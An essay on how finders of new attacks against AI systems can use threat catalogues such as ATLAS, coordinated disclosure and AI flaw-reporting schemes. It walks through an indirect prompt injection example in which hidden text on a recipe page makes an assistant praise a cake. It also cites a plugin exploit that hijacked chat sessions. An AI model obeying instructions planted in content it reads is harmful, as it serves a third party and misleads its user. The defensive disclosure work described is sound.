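# Disclosing New Attack Techniques Against AI Systems: Proposing Them to a Threat Catalogue or Documenting the Gap

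## What a new attack technique is, and what its finder can do with it

A threat catalogue is a shared, maintained list of attack techniques or risks, with stable names or identifiers that let people defending different AI systems tell when they are worried about the same thing. Sometimes a team demonstrates an attack and finds no catalogue entry that fits. It can then propose a new entry to a catalogue's maintainers, publish a gap note (a statement in its paper that the catalogue has no entry for the attack), do both, or wait. Whichever option it chooses, the developers of the vulnerable systems should also hear about the attack.

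Which of these makes sense depends a lot on exactly what the team has found, and everyday words like "attack", "bug" and "exploit" are too imprecise to specify that.

### One attack, five terms

Suppose a baker posts a lemon cake recipe on the web and adds a sentence, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI assistant that reads the page to call this the best lemon cake in the country. When a visitor asks an assistant for the ingredients, it fetches the page, and its language model receives the hidden sentence in the same stream of text as the recipe. The assistant lists the ingredients and then praises the cake. Nobody is harmed, but the baker has made someone else's assistant follow the hidden instruction.

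| Term | Meaning | In the lemon-cake case |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of flaw that can give rise to vulnerabilities in many systems | Language models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from text they only have to read |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in a particular system that an attacker can exploit | One assistant, in one version, passes hidden page text to its model and shows the user whatever comes back |
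| Technique | A general way of attacking a class of systems, described apart from any one product or incident | Planting instructions in content that an assistant will later fetch |
| Procedure | One concrete use of a technique, with its steps and its target | This sentence, in white letters, on this page, aimed at that assistant |
| Incident | An event that actually or potentially endangers a system's security | A visitor's assistant repeats the baker's praise |

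Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues apply the cybersecurity terms weakness, vulnerability and incident to AI in *Position*, a paper with figures from June 2025. They count an event as an incident even if it only potentially endangers a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The baker's trick is an incident by this definition because it tampers with the integrity of an answer.

The terms "technique" and "procedure" come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses password theft to explain the catalogue's levels. The intruder's goal, obtaining credentials, is the tactic. Dumping credentials from a machine is a technique, and dumping them from one particular Windows component is a sub-technique. Running a PowerShell script to do this on a victim's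 computer is a procedure. ATT&CK's procedure examples are all observed uses by real adversaries, so a cake page that only ever ran in a laboratory would not appear among them.

The cake page uses an old technique called indirect prompt injection, listed as AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Indirect* describes an adversary who injects prompts, possibly hidden from the user, through a separate data channel such as text or multimedia from databases or websites. That wording is broad enough that if the baker moves the sentence into an image, or spells it in invisible characters, only the procedure is new. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, point out that one technique may have many procedures and that defenders often cannot know all of them in advance. Taking a new procedure for a new technique is probably the easiest mistake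 to make, and it leads a team to report a gap that does not exist.

One discovery can also belong at several levels at once. MITRE lists a privacy leak in ChatGPT's plugins among the case studies behind its 2023 additions to ATLAS. An attacker could feed a malicious website through a plugin, take control of the chat session and extract the conversation's history. The vulnerability was one company's to handle, but it was also evidence for a technique that concerned everyone who lets a language model read web pages.

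### What each catalogue lists

Catalogues differ in their unit, so "no entry" means something different in each.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in particular products. Bieringer and colleagues cite CVE-2023-25661, a flaw related to TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. One assistant's mishandling of the cake page might conceivably get a CVE number, but indirect prompt injection in general could not, because it is not a flaw in any one product.

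Each entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes a weakness, which is a type of flaw in software or hardware. A vulnerability with a CVE number may result from one of these weaknesses.

ATT&CK catalogues attack techniques. MITRE started it in 2013 to describe what intruders do once inside a Windows network, and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main part, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK at a middle level, below broad models of an attack's phases and above databases of specific exploits, because at that level a defender can match an attacker's action to a countermeasure. They also warn that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software. A technique's absence from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that the technique is new.

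ATLAS also accepts new techniques for attacking systems that contain AI. MITRE (2023) bases it on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams (testers who play the attacker) and security groups. In September 2025, it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. That month, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique gained a maturity label for the evidence behind it. MITRE labels techniques shown to work in research "Feasible".

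The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), an international organisation best known for its Top 10 list of security problems in web applications, also publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. That list includes prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. OWASP calls the items vulnerabilities, but each covers a kind of flaw found across many applications, so it is closer to a weakness or a general risk. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, note that the list is not meant to describe attackers' tactics and techniques in detail. A new technique will usually fit under one of the ten headings, so a match is little evidence that someone has already described it.

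NIST AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, lists classes of attack drawn from more than 400 references. The classes are close to techniques, but NIST sorts them by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective, so one technique can appear several times. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and Kiribuchi and colleagues find that the same attack also appears as NISTAML.027, "Misaligned Outputs". Model poisoning (corrupting the model itself) has three identifiers.

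A gap is therefore always a gap in one catalogue, on one date. Kiribuchi and colleagues name five attacks that they did not find in ATLAS:

- attribute inference and property inference, which recover facts about individuals in the training data or about the data as a whole;
- prompt stealing;
- adversarial fine-tuning, which misuses further training of a model;
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory chips.

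Their own comparison with NIST's taxonomy matches four of the five to a NIST entry. Only adversarial fine-tuning is missing from both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. A search of ATLAS alone can show that ATLAS has no entry for a technique, but not that nobody has catalogued it.

Dates matter as much, because the catalogues change. MITRE's notes on version 20 of ATT&CK mention new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques, and Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, lists AI prompt injection among them. The previous version mentioned hidden prompts within another technique's entry. A copy of that text hosted by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE's research centre with industry members) mentions adversaries who use invisible Unicode characters to embed prompt injections in emails or documents. If Rees is right, a paper that said in September 2026 that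 ATT&CK had no separate entry for prompt injection was correct then but out of date a month later. ATLAS now changes even faster, with monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

### Four different acts

Suppose a team had found three assistants that followed the instructions on the cake page before anyone had catalogued indirect prompt injection. The team would have four options.

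The finder can privately notify the three developers so that they can fix the problem or at least give users some protection. The message has to include the exact hidden sentence, the version of the assistant, and a record of its response.

The finder can publish a paper, which anyone can read, including people who want to use the technique to cause harm. Reviewers will want the method and the success rates, and other researchers will want enough detail to repeat the work.

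The finder can propose a catalogue entry. Unlike the developers, the handful of maintainers who read the proposal need a description of the technique that leaves out particular products, explains how it relates to existing entries, and includes whatever is known about detecting or preventing it. Writing this takes separate work, and the maintainers may reject the proposal. MITRE asks potential contributors to ATT&CK to get in touch before they spend long on a write-up, because its staff may already be working on the same technique. For ATLAS, Cunningham and Dotter describe new submission workflows for techniques, mitigations and case studies.

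Or it can write a gap note. That costs a sentence or two, usually among the paper's limitations, and asks nobody to do anything. Kiribuchi and colleagues wrote theirs while comparing their guide with earlier frameworks. Anthropic made a broader statement of the same sort about ATT&CK in June 2026, after its Frontier Red Team had mapped 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity onto the catalogue. As IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) relays it, the team concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI so dangerous. (Those were attackers who used AI, which is a different subject from attacks on AI systems, but the form of the statement is the same.)

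People confuse these acts in a few ways. "We disclosed the attack" can mean a private email or a public preprint. A team that has told three developers may feel that it has told "the field", even though the maintainers of ATLAS have heard nothing. A gap note can look like a request for an entry, though no one may ever forward it to the people who could write one. Strom and colleagues list conference presentations, blogs and social media among the places where MITRE looks for new material, so a paper can still lead to an entry without a proposal, but the team can't count on that.

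Reporting an incident is different from reporting a technique or a vulnerability. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) set up an AI Incident Sharing scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data about real events in working AI systems. A team that has tested the cake page only on its own accounts has a technique and a few vulnerabilities to report, but no incident.

The finder can combine these acts freely, but their order matters, mostly because nobody can take back a publication. Notifying the three developers before the paper comes out gives them a head start; otherwise they learn of the attack at the same time as any attacker who reads the paper. A catalogue entry is also a publication, so one that goes live before the developers are notified removes that head start in much the same way, even if it gives fewer details.

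It is less clear whether the proposal or the paper should come first. An early proposal lets the maintainers settle on a name that the paper can then use, so the technique doesn't end up with two names. But MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public reports and research, so the paper may have to come before a proposal to ATT&CK. Either way, the gap note goes out with the paper, and it can mention any proposal the team has already submitted. If the maintainers accept the proposal before the paper appears, the team can replace the note with the new identifier.

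### Why "responsible disclosure" answers only part of the question

"Responsible disclosure" is a term from software security. It assumes that a product has a flaw and that one company makes the product and can repair it. The finder tells the company, they agree on some time for a fix, and the details come out afterwards. "Coordinated disclosure" is a less moralising name for much the same practice. Every step presupposes a vulnerability, because only a vulnerability has an owner to notify and a patch to wait for.

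The scheme works fairly well for any one assistant that obeys the cake page. For the technique itself, it is hard to say who should get the email, because the list would include every developer whose assistant reads web pages, including small firms the team has never heard of and firms that don't exist yet. Bieringer and colleagues see the same difficulty across AI security. The attacks they survey are generally independent of the model, so an evasion attack (altering an input to change the output) may affect any model that takes inputs, and a fix may not be possible. They conclude that how to carry out responsible disclosure for AI remains an open question.

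The contrast they draw between AI and ordinary software seems only half right. Attack techniques have always been broader than what one vendor can patch. ATT&CK, for example, describes ways of dumping credentials on more than one operating system, and no single patch would stop them all. With AI, the flaw in a single product may not be fixable either, so a team that waits for a fix before publishing might never publish.

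The finder must also decide whether, and in what form, to tell those who will never be on the notification list, such as a company that has connected someone else's model to its customers' email. Bieringer and colleagues would put little effort into new descriptions, because they think overviews such as ATLAS already cover the weaknesses that nearly all models share. They want reporting to concentrate on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. Their argument is persuasive for variations on a known technique, and another way to hide a sentence on a web page probably needs no new entry. It is weaker for a technique that the overviews lack, and the list that Kiribuchi and colleagues drew up in 2025 suggests that there are some. A company that checks its defences against ATLAS will not test for an attack that ATLAS does not list, even if three developers have quietly fixed it.

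## How software vulnerability disclosure works, and why details wait for a fix

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain malformed image crashes a phone's photo viewer, and that an attacker could use the crash to run code on the phone. If she publishes the details immediately, everyone who owns the phone is at risk until the manufacturer ships a patch and they install it. If she tells only the manufacturer, it may ignore her report for a year while someone else finds the same flaw and uses it. The usual compromise in software security is to withhold the details until there is a fix, but only up to a date that both sides know in advance.

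### From report to publication

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) describes the steps in a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft never became a standard, but most of it will be familiar to anyone who reports a flaw today.

1. **Report.** The researcher checks that the crash is real, repeatable and not already known. She sends the vendor everything it needs to reproduce the crash, including any code, and records the date.
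2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms within seven days that it has the report. An automatic reply is acceptable if it gives a date for a proper follow-up.
3. **Validation.** The vendor reproduces the crash and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product. If other vendors use the same code, it has to tell them or ask a coordinator (a third party that helps the two sides work together) to do so.
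4. **Fix.** The vendor finds the cause and writes a patch or a workaround, ideally within 30 days, and preferably lets the researcher test it. If it needs longer, it owes her specific reasons.
5. **Identifier.** The flaw gets a CVE number. Many vendors can assign numbers for their own products. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers the cases in which no affected vendor can or will: the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded coordinator, then assigns the number itself.
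6. **Advisory.** The vendor tells its customers which products have the flaw, how serious it is and what to install.
7. **Publication of details.** The vendor may ask the researcher to hold back the technical details for up to 30 more days while customers install the patch.

Christey and Wysopal warned vendors and customers not to rely too much on that last delay. Anyone with the patch can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw. The delay makes an attacker's work harder, but it also keeps information from defenders who want to write detection rules or check that the patch works.

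If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can accept or decline the case. If CERT/CC accepts, it plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, so the vendor cannot delay publication by ignoring CERT/CC's emails. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* also mentions reporters who notify the vendor and then publish on their own.

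A vendor may also answer that it won't fix the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, then publishes the details with the label "WontFix". Google Project Zero (2019) reasons that if the vendor does not regard the report as a security problem, the usual restrictions on discussing it no longer apply. This policy puts some pressure on vendors to assess reports carefully, but it does little for users of a product whose flaw is real and can't be fixed.

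### How deadlines became the compromise

Before deadlines became common, many vendors wanted researchers to stay silent until a patch was ready, however long that took. Supporters of "full disclosure" published everything at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, partly because private reports seemed to achieve little. Christey and Wysopal acknowledged that some vendors ignored reports or fixed flaws secretly for fear of bad publicity. In CERT/CC's experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

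In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would still not publish exploits (code that shows how to attack the flaw), according to Government Technology. CERT/CC considers 45 days a hard enough deadline for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help.

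Christey and Wysopal's proposal of 30 days' notice was less popular. In *Re* (Christey, 2002), a mailing-list reply from August of that year, Christey answered the bug hunter Georgi Guninski, who had objected to the idea that anyone who does not hand new flaws to "established parties" is irresponsible. He said the next version of the draft would only suggest using third parties. In December he explained, in another *Re* (2002), why he and Wysopal had withdrawn the draft. Many people in the IETF's security group doubted that a body for technical protocols should adopt rules for human behaviour. Even the basic 30 days' notice was controversial, because some researchers wanted less and some vendors wanted more.

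Project Zero's researchers had tried letting vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. The team settled on a 90-day deadline, and in 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch. If the photo viewer's manufacturer ships a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, it normally publishes that day. In 2021 the team hoped to shorten the two periods to 84 and 28 days the next year (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*), but they are still 90 and 30.

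The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, does not prescribe a number of days before disclosure. It requires a vendor's disclosure policy to include only a contact mechanism, and it makes a disclosure timeline optional (ISO, 2018).

| | When the details come out | Exceptions | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christey and Wysopal | After a fix (target: 30 days) and up to 30 days' grace | Extensions for vendors acting in good faith | Expired draft |
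| CERT/CC | 45 days after the initial report, patched or not | Earlier for active exploitation; later for changes to standards or core parts of operating systems | In force |
| Google Project Zero | 30 days after a fix that arrives within 90 days; otherwise on day 90 | 14 days' grace if a patch is close, with publication on day 120; a 7-day deadline if attackers already use the flaw | In force |
| ISO | No fixed number of days | None | Confirmed in 2024; revision under way |

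ISO began revising the standard in October 2025. It has widened the proposed scope from vendors to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", which would include researchers and coordinators.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. It names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) says the reason for the trial is what he calls the upstream patch gap. If the photo viewer's flaw is in another company's component, that company can fix it long before the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update. With an early notice, the manufacturer knows to ask about the flaw.

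On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker for the trial, listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median of 42 days from report to closure and a maximum of 101. For 46 of them, the entry for the first user device known to be protected was "Unknown". So the team can usually tell when a vendor has fixed a flaw, but not when the fix reaches users' devices. Another six reports were past their deadline without a fix. Five of those concerned Google's own products, Android or Pixel, and two dated from 17 March.

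### Does a deadline make vendors patch sooner?

The economic argument starts from the fact that the vendor pays for the patch while its customers bear most of the losses from attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the photo viewer's manufacturer saves $10,000 for each day it delays the patch. Attackers who already know the flaw cost users $40,000 a day, but the manufacturer loses only a tenth of that amount, through refunds and lost sales. Waiting saves the manufacturer $10,000 a day and costs it $4,000, so it waits, even though the manufacturer and its users together would be better off with the patch.

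Now suppose publication would attract more attackers and raise users' losses to $200,000 a day. The manufacturer would bear a tenth of that, $20,000 a day, so it has a reason to finish the patch before the deadline. If it misses the deadline, users are much worse off than they were under secrecy. A deadline therefore helps users mainly by pushing manufacturers to patch in time, so that researchers seldom have to publish details of an unpatched flaw.

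*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner who chooses how long to delay publication of a vulnerability and a vendor who then chooses when to release its patch. The vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, so the planner does better by shortening the delay. In the model, a longer delay does not always produce a better patch, even though a hurried vendor might be expected to write a bad one.

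Some evidence suggests that vendors behave this way. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used data from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not handle, perhaps because they had better lines of communication with CERT/CC or valued its analysis. These are observational data, and flaws published instantly may differ from those reported quietly. A patch that arrives 29 days sooner may still leave users worse off if publishing the flaw helped attackers before the patch was ready.

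Project Zero's record suggests that a firm deadline can work without much publication before a fix. By 29 July 2025, it had published, without an available patch, 95 of the 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day deadline, and it calculates that vendors fixed 95.5% in time. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period. However, Project Zero has much more leverage than most researchers. Some vendors prioritize its reports over reports without a deadline, and a graduate student who sets the same deadline may not get the same response.

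### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A disclosure deadline makes sense only if keeping a flaw secret can harm users. If nobody else were ever going to find the photo viewer's flaw, the researcher could best protect users by never mentioning it.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla came close to arguing this for software flaws in general. If a program contains thousands of flaws, removing one barely reduces the number left for attackers, who probably wouldn't have found that particular one anyway. Announcing the patch, however, alerts every attacker to the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix. Rescorla searched a public vulnerability database for signs that years of finding and fixing flaws had made programs noticeably less buggy. He found no clear improvement, although most of the assumptions he chose favoured bug hunting.

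His argument depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw, and two estimates from 2017 differ. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that a private group had kept secret. After a year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile, and the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and a widely used encryption library. They estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

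The gap is larger over a 90-day embargo than over a year. At a steady rate, 5.7% a year is roughly 1.4% in 90 days, compared with Herr and colleagues' figure of 20% for Android.

Much of the difference probably comes from the source of the flaws. The private group kept exploits that were worth keeping, which favours flaws that are hard to find, and the RAND team could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products, where many people search the same code, often for rewards. Their figure seems the better guide for a flaw in a well-known product that anyone can test. However, it counts only people who reported what they found, so it misses discoveries by criminals. Neither study measures how often an attacker finds and uses a flaw during an embargo, which is the number a researcher would most like to have. Project Zero admits that it can't know whether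 this has happened in any given case, but thinks it happens often enough to justify a deadline.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The usual disclosure timetable was especially hard to follow in 2017, when researchers found a class of attack that affected most of the computer industry. Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can recover secrets from those traces by carefully measuring timings. One attack, Meltdown, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel chips. Another, Spectre, made other programs leak their data and worked on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

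Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to those three companies on 1 June 2017, as he recounts in *Reading Privileged Memory with a Side-Channel* (2018). The group that knew about it then grew to include the makers of the main operating systems and the large cloud companies, which needed time to prepare updates. They planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

The secret got out because developers were working on the fix in public. Outsiders noticed Linux developers rushing through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. In late December an AMD engineer explained on an open mailing list why AMD's chips did not need the change, and mentioned speculative memory access. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported on an Intel design flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned. Project Zero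 counts 216 days from report to publication, the longest of the ten extensions it lists.

Many competing companies managed to keep Meltdown and Spectre secret for seven months, but the embargo never covered everyone who knew, because other teams had found the attacks independently during the same year. It also left out people who needed to know. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system learned of the attacks when the public did, and Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

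Project Zero generally declines to share its reports with third parties because it has seen embargo groups lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC is more willing to include any trusted party that can help with a fix, sometimes even vendors whose products don't have the flaw. Spectre partly supports both positions, because fixing it required more than three companies, but each additional party told about it made a leak more likely.

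The updates blocked Meltdown on the systems that installed them, but they only made Spectre harder to use, and researchers kept finding related attacks for years. By publishing, the companies let people outside the original group look for those attacks and redesign software around the weakness.

### AI bug finders and the 90-day window

The rediscovery estimates predate AI systems that can find serious flaws by themselves. If many people now use similar models to search the same code, they will presumably find the same flaws more often, and each flaw will stay secret for less time. This supports shorter deadlines, but a vendor that receives far more reports may need longer to deal with each one.

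So far, neither consideration has changed the main deadlines at Project Zero or CERT/CC. Big Sleep, an AI bug finder built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, joined the 2025 trial of early announcements, but Willis justified the announcements by citing slow patching further down the supply chain, not AI. Reports that Project Zero filed on 30 October 2026 still had a 90-day deadline, and CERT/CC's deadline is still 45 days, as it was in 2000.

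A single vendor's workload can still be heavy. Project Zero sent Apple 14 reports about image-processing code on 25 August 2026, and 10 were still open in early November. The tracker doesn't record whether a person or an AI found them. If deadlines do change, it may well be because vendors can't keep up.

### What the practice relies on

Coordinated disclosure suits the photo viewer because the flaw has one owner, the manufacturer, which has the code, the authority to change it and a way to reach users. The process can still work when a flaw has a few dozen owners, as it did with Spectre, though with more delay and more leaks. The same was roughly true of Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious code from human reviewers that affected many programming tools. In AI, it is often less clear who owns a flaw. Bieringer and colleagues also point out that companies often keep their models and data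 confidential, which makes a reported flaw hard for anyone else to reproduce.

The practice also assumes that a fix is possible. The researcher accepts some risk during the embargo because she expects a patch when it ends. Christey and Wysopal already acknowledged that an insecure design could take more than 30 days to fix, and CERT/CC extends its schedule when the fix requires changing a standard. If a design problem has no known fix, the embargo has no clear end point.

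Finally, the flaw has to stay secret until the embargo ends. The photo viewer's flaw has a fair chance of staying secret for 90 days, because finding it takes skill and turning a crash into a working attack takes more. Project Zero relies on the same difficulty when it publishes an unpatched flaw, since its reports usually describe only one part of a full attack. But it notes that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer to wait for ones that need little extra work, such as design flaws and logic errors. The hidden sentence on the cake page is closer to those, because anyone who views the page's source can read it, and copying it takes no skill.

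## Notifying developers when an AI attack has no single owner or patch

Suppose the team with the cake page writes to the developers of the three assistants that followed its instructions. The first developer built its assistant on another company's language model and replies that that company should fix the problem. The company thinks the developer should filter web pages before the model reads them. The second developer blocks the exact sentence used in the attack, but a reworded version works the next day. The third has no address for such reports. All of these companies may be acting in good faith, but the team has no patch to wait for.

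### What makes an AI flaw hard to hand over

Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because most attacks work on many models.

A CVE entry usually concerns software that other people can inspect, even if it's copyrighted. When the model and data are secret, the team can show an assistant praising the cake, but neither the team nor a coordinator checking the report can show why this happened. Bieringer and colleagues suggest working out the underlying cause and reproducing it on a second, public model with independent data. Their example is a string of text that makes a language model repeat sensitive training data. Other developers could then test their own models without seeing the first company's. This only works if the researchers have found the right cause, which may be very hard from outside.

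It is also unclear who owns the flaw. The bad behaviour might come from polluted training data, from model weights a developer took from another company, or from code. Bieringer and colleagues think it may sometimes be impossible to prove which. They also cite research showing that people in companies tend to assume security is another team's job. With AI, a report can go back and forth between the security team and the machine-learning team before it reaches a supplier.

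Finally, one attack can take many forms. Researchers often have dozens, sometimes hundreds, of methods for computing a malicious change to an input. Most defences for large models are immature and hard to evaluate. The developer who blocked the team's sentence has stopped one procedure but not the underlying technique.

### Is adapting the software process "doomed to fail"?

These are real obstacles, but the conclusion seems too strong. Bieringer and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that it "remains undetermined" whether incremental adaptation could be enough. Several of their remedies also adapt software practice: exact version numbers, a list of the components in each system, and a trusted third party that receives reports.

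Their main subject is incident reporting, which must include a lot of information about causes for other organisations to learn from it. A team that emails a developer can include much less. The developer already has the model, the data and the logs, so it can look for the cause itself once it can reproduce the behaviour.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point to similar differences, agree that coordinated disclosure won't work for AI without substantial changes, and propose to rebuild the process. They think much of the difficulty is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that describes an easy way to get any message past a spam filter is valuable, but a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only show that the filter needs more training data.

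They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states both in an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for and where it falls short. A report then goes through these steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs, together with outputs that the model should not have produced.
2. The vendor checks that the samples support the report, and then whether the behaviour violates the card.
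3. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel.
4. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a flaw, an automated system reruns the samples from time to time, because a flaw that one version fixes may return in the next.

The panel addresses the confidentiality problem fairly directly, since it could examine a vendor's private data without sharing them with the finder. The card is weaker because the vendor writes it. In one sample scope statement from Cattell and colleagues, the vendor declares that its model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. To limit such exclusions, Cattell and colleagues would bring a use into scope once enough people adopt it, whatever the vendor originally intended, but they don't specify how many people would be enough.

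*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a neutral body that would assign CVE-style numbers to confirmed AI safety problems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing on reports.

Some evidence suggests that adapted processes can work. At the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistical evidence of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the trial showed the approach is feasible, although one of its co-authors, Avijit Ghosh, also co-wrote the original proposal. The approach also faced an easier test at an organised event with a willing model developer than it would with a vendor that doesn't want the report.

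Sometimes the ordinary disclosure process has worked with hardly any adaptation. Google researchers used what they called a divergence attack to make ChatGPT reveal training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the researchers told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days. Because one company ran the product, the researchers could report the attack directly to it.

The software process seems usable for telling a developer about a flaw, but it assumes that an embargo ends with a fix, and often there is none. For flaws without a fix, Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. This would spread out the work of preparing defences and give developers time to adapt. Batching makes sense for new variations on a known attack such as prompt injection. For a new technique, waiting to fill a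 batch would delay the first warning, which is probably the most useful one.

### What vendors agree to receive

A vendor first has to accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. The share was 8% among model providers and 68% among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms.

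Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often their policies put some common types of problem in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
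| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, but vendors seem much more willing to accept a report that looks like an ordinary security breach than one about what a model says. Whether they accept a report can depend on how the finder demonstrates the technique. Microsoft's bounty programme, as Cattell and colleagues describe it, excluded prompt injection unless it reached privileged information belonging to other users. A prompt injection in a cake page that produces only praise would fail that test, but the same technique would pass if it were used to read another user's email.

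Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for exclusion, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five objected that the behaviour was hard to reproduce. Two said they could not patch the problem. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

Those can be sensible reasons not to pay a bounty, but they are poor reasons for a finder to stay silent, especially if the technique works on many products and could be used for more harmful purposes in some of them. Some vendors therefore accept AI reports through a separate channel, even when their bounty programme excludes such reports. Finders should also read the legal terms. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause, which offers researchers some protection from legal action, in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of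 those that do not.

### Twelve reporting systems and one proposed form

A team that wants to warn several developers currently has to do most of the work itself. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who file reports and people who receive them.

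Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to the flaw they had found. Even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Of the 12 reporting systems, only three accept anonymous reports, nine provide a route to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them.

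OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while MITRE's ATLAS form for reporting incidents, which is separate from the ATLAS process for proposing techniques, has 53. A longer form can save the recipient a lot of time. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A developer trying to reproduce a flaw needs to know which of these the finder used, but most forms have a structured field only for the model's name. However, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that too many required fields would put people off reporting.

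Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will. The other forms' omission is strange, because a developer that learns of a technique two days before the paper is published has quite different priorities from one that has two months.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to let a finder write one report and send it to many recipients. It works roughly as follows:

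1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30.
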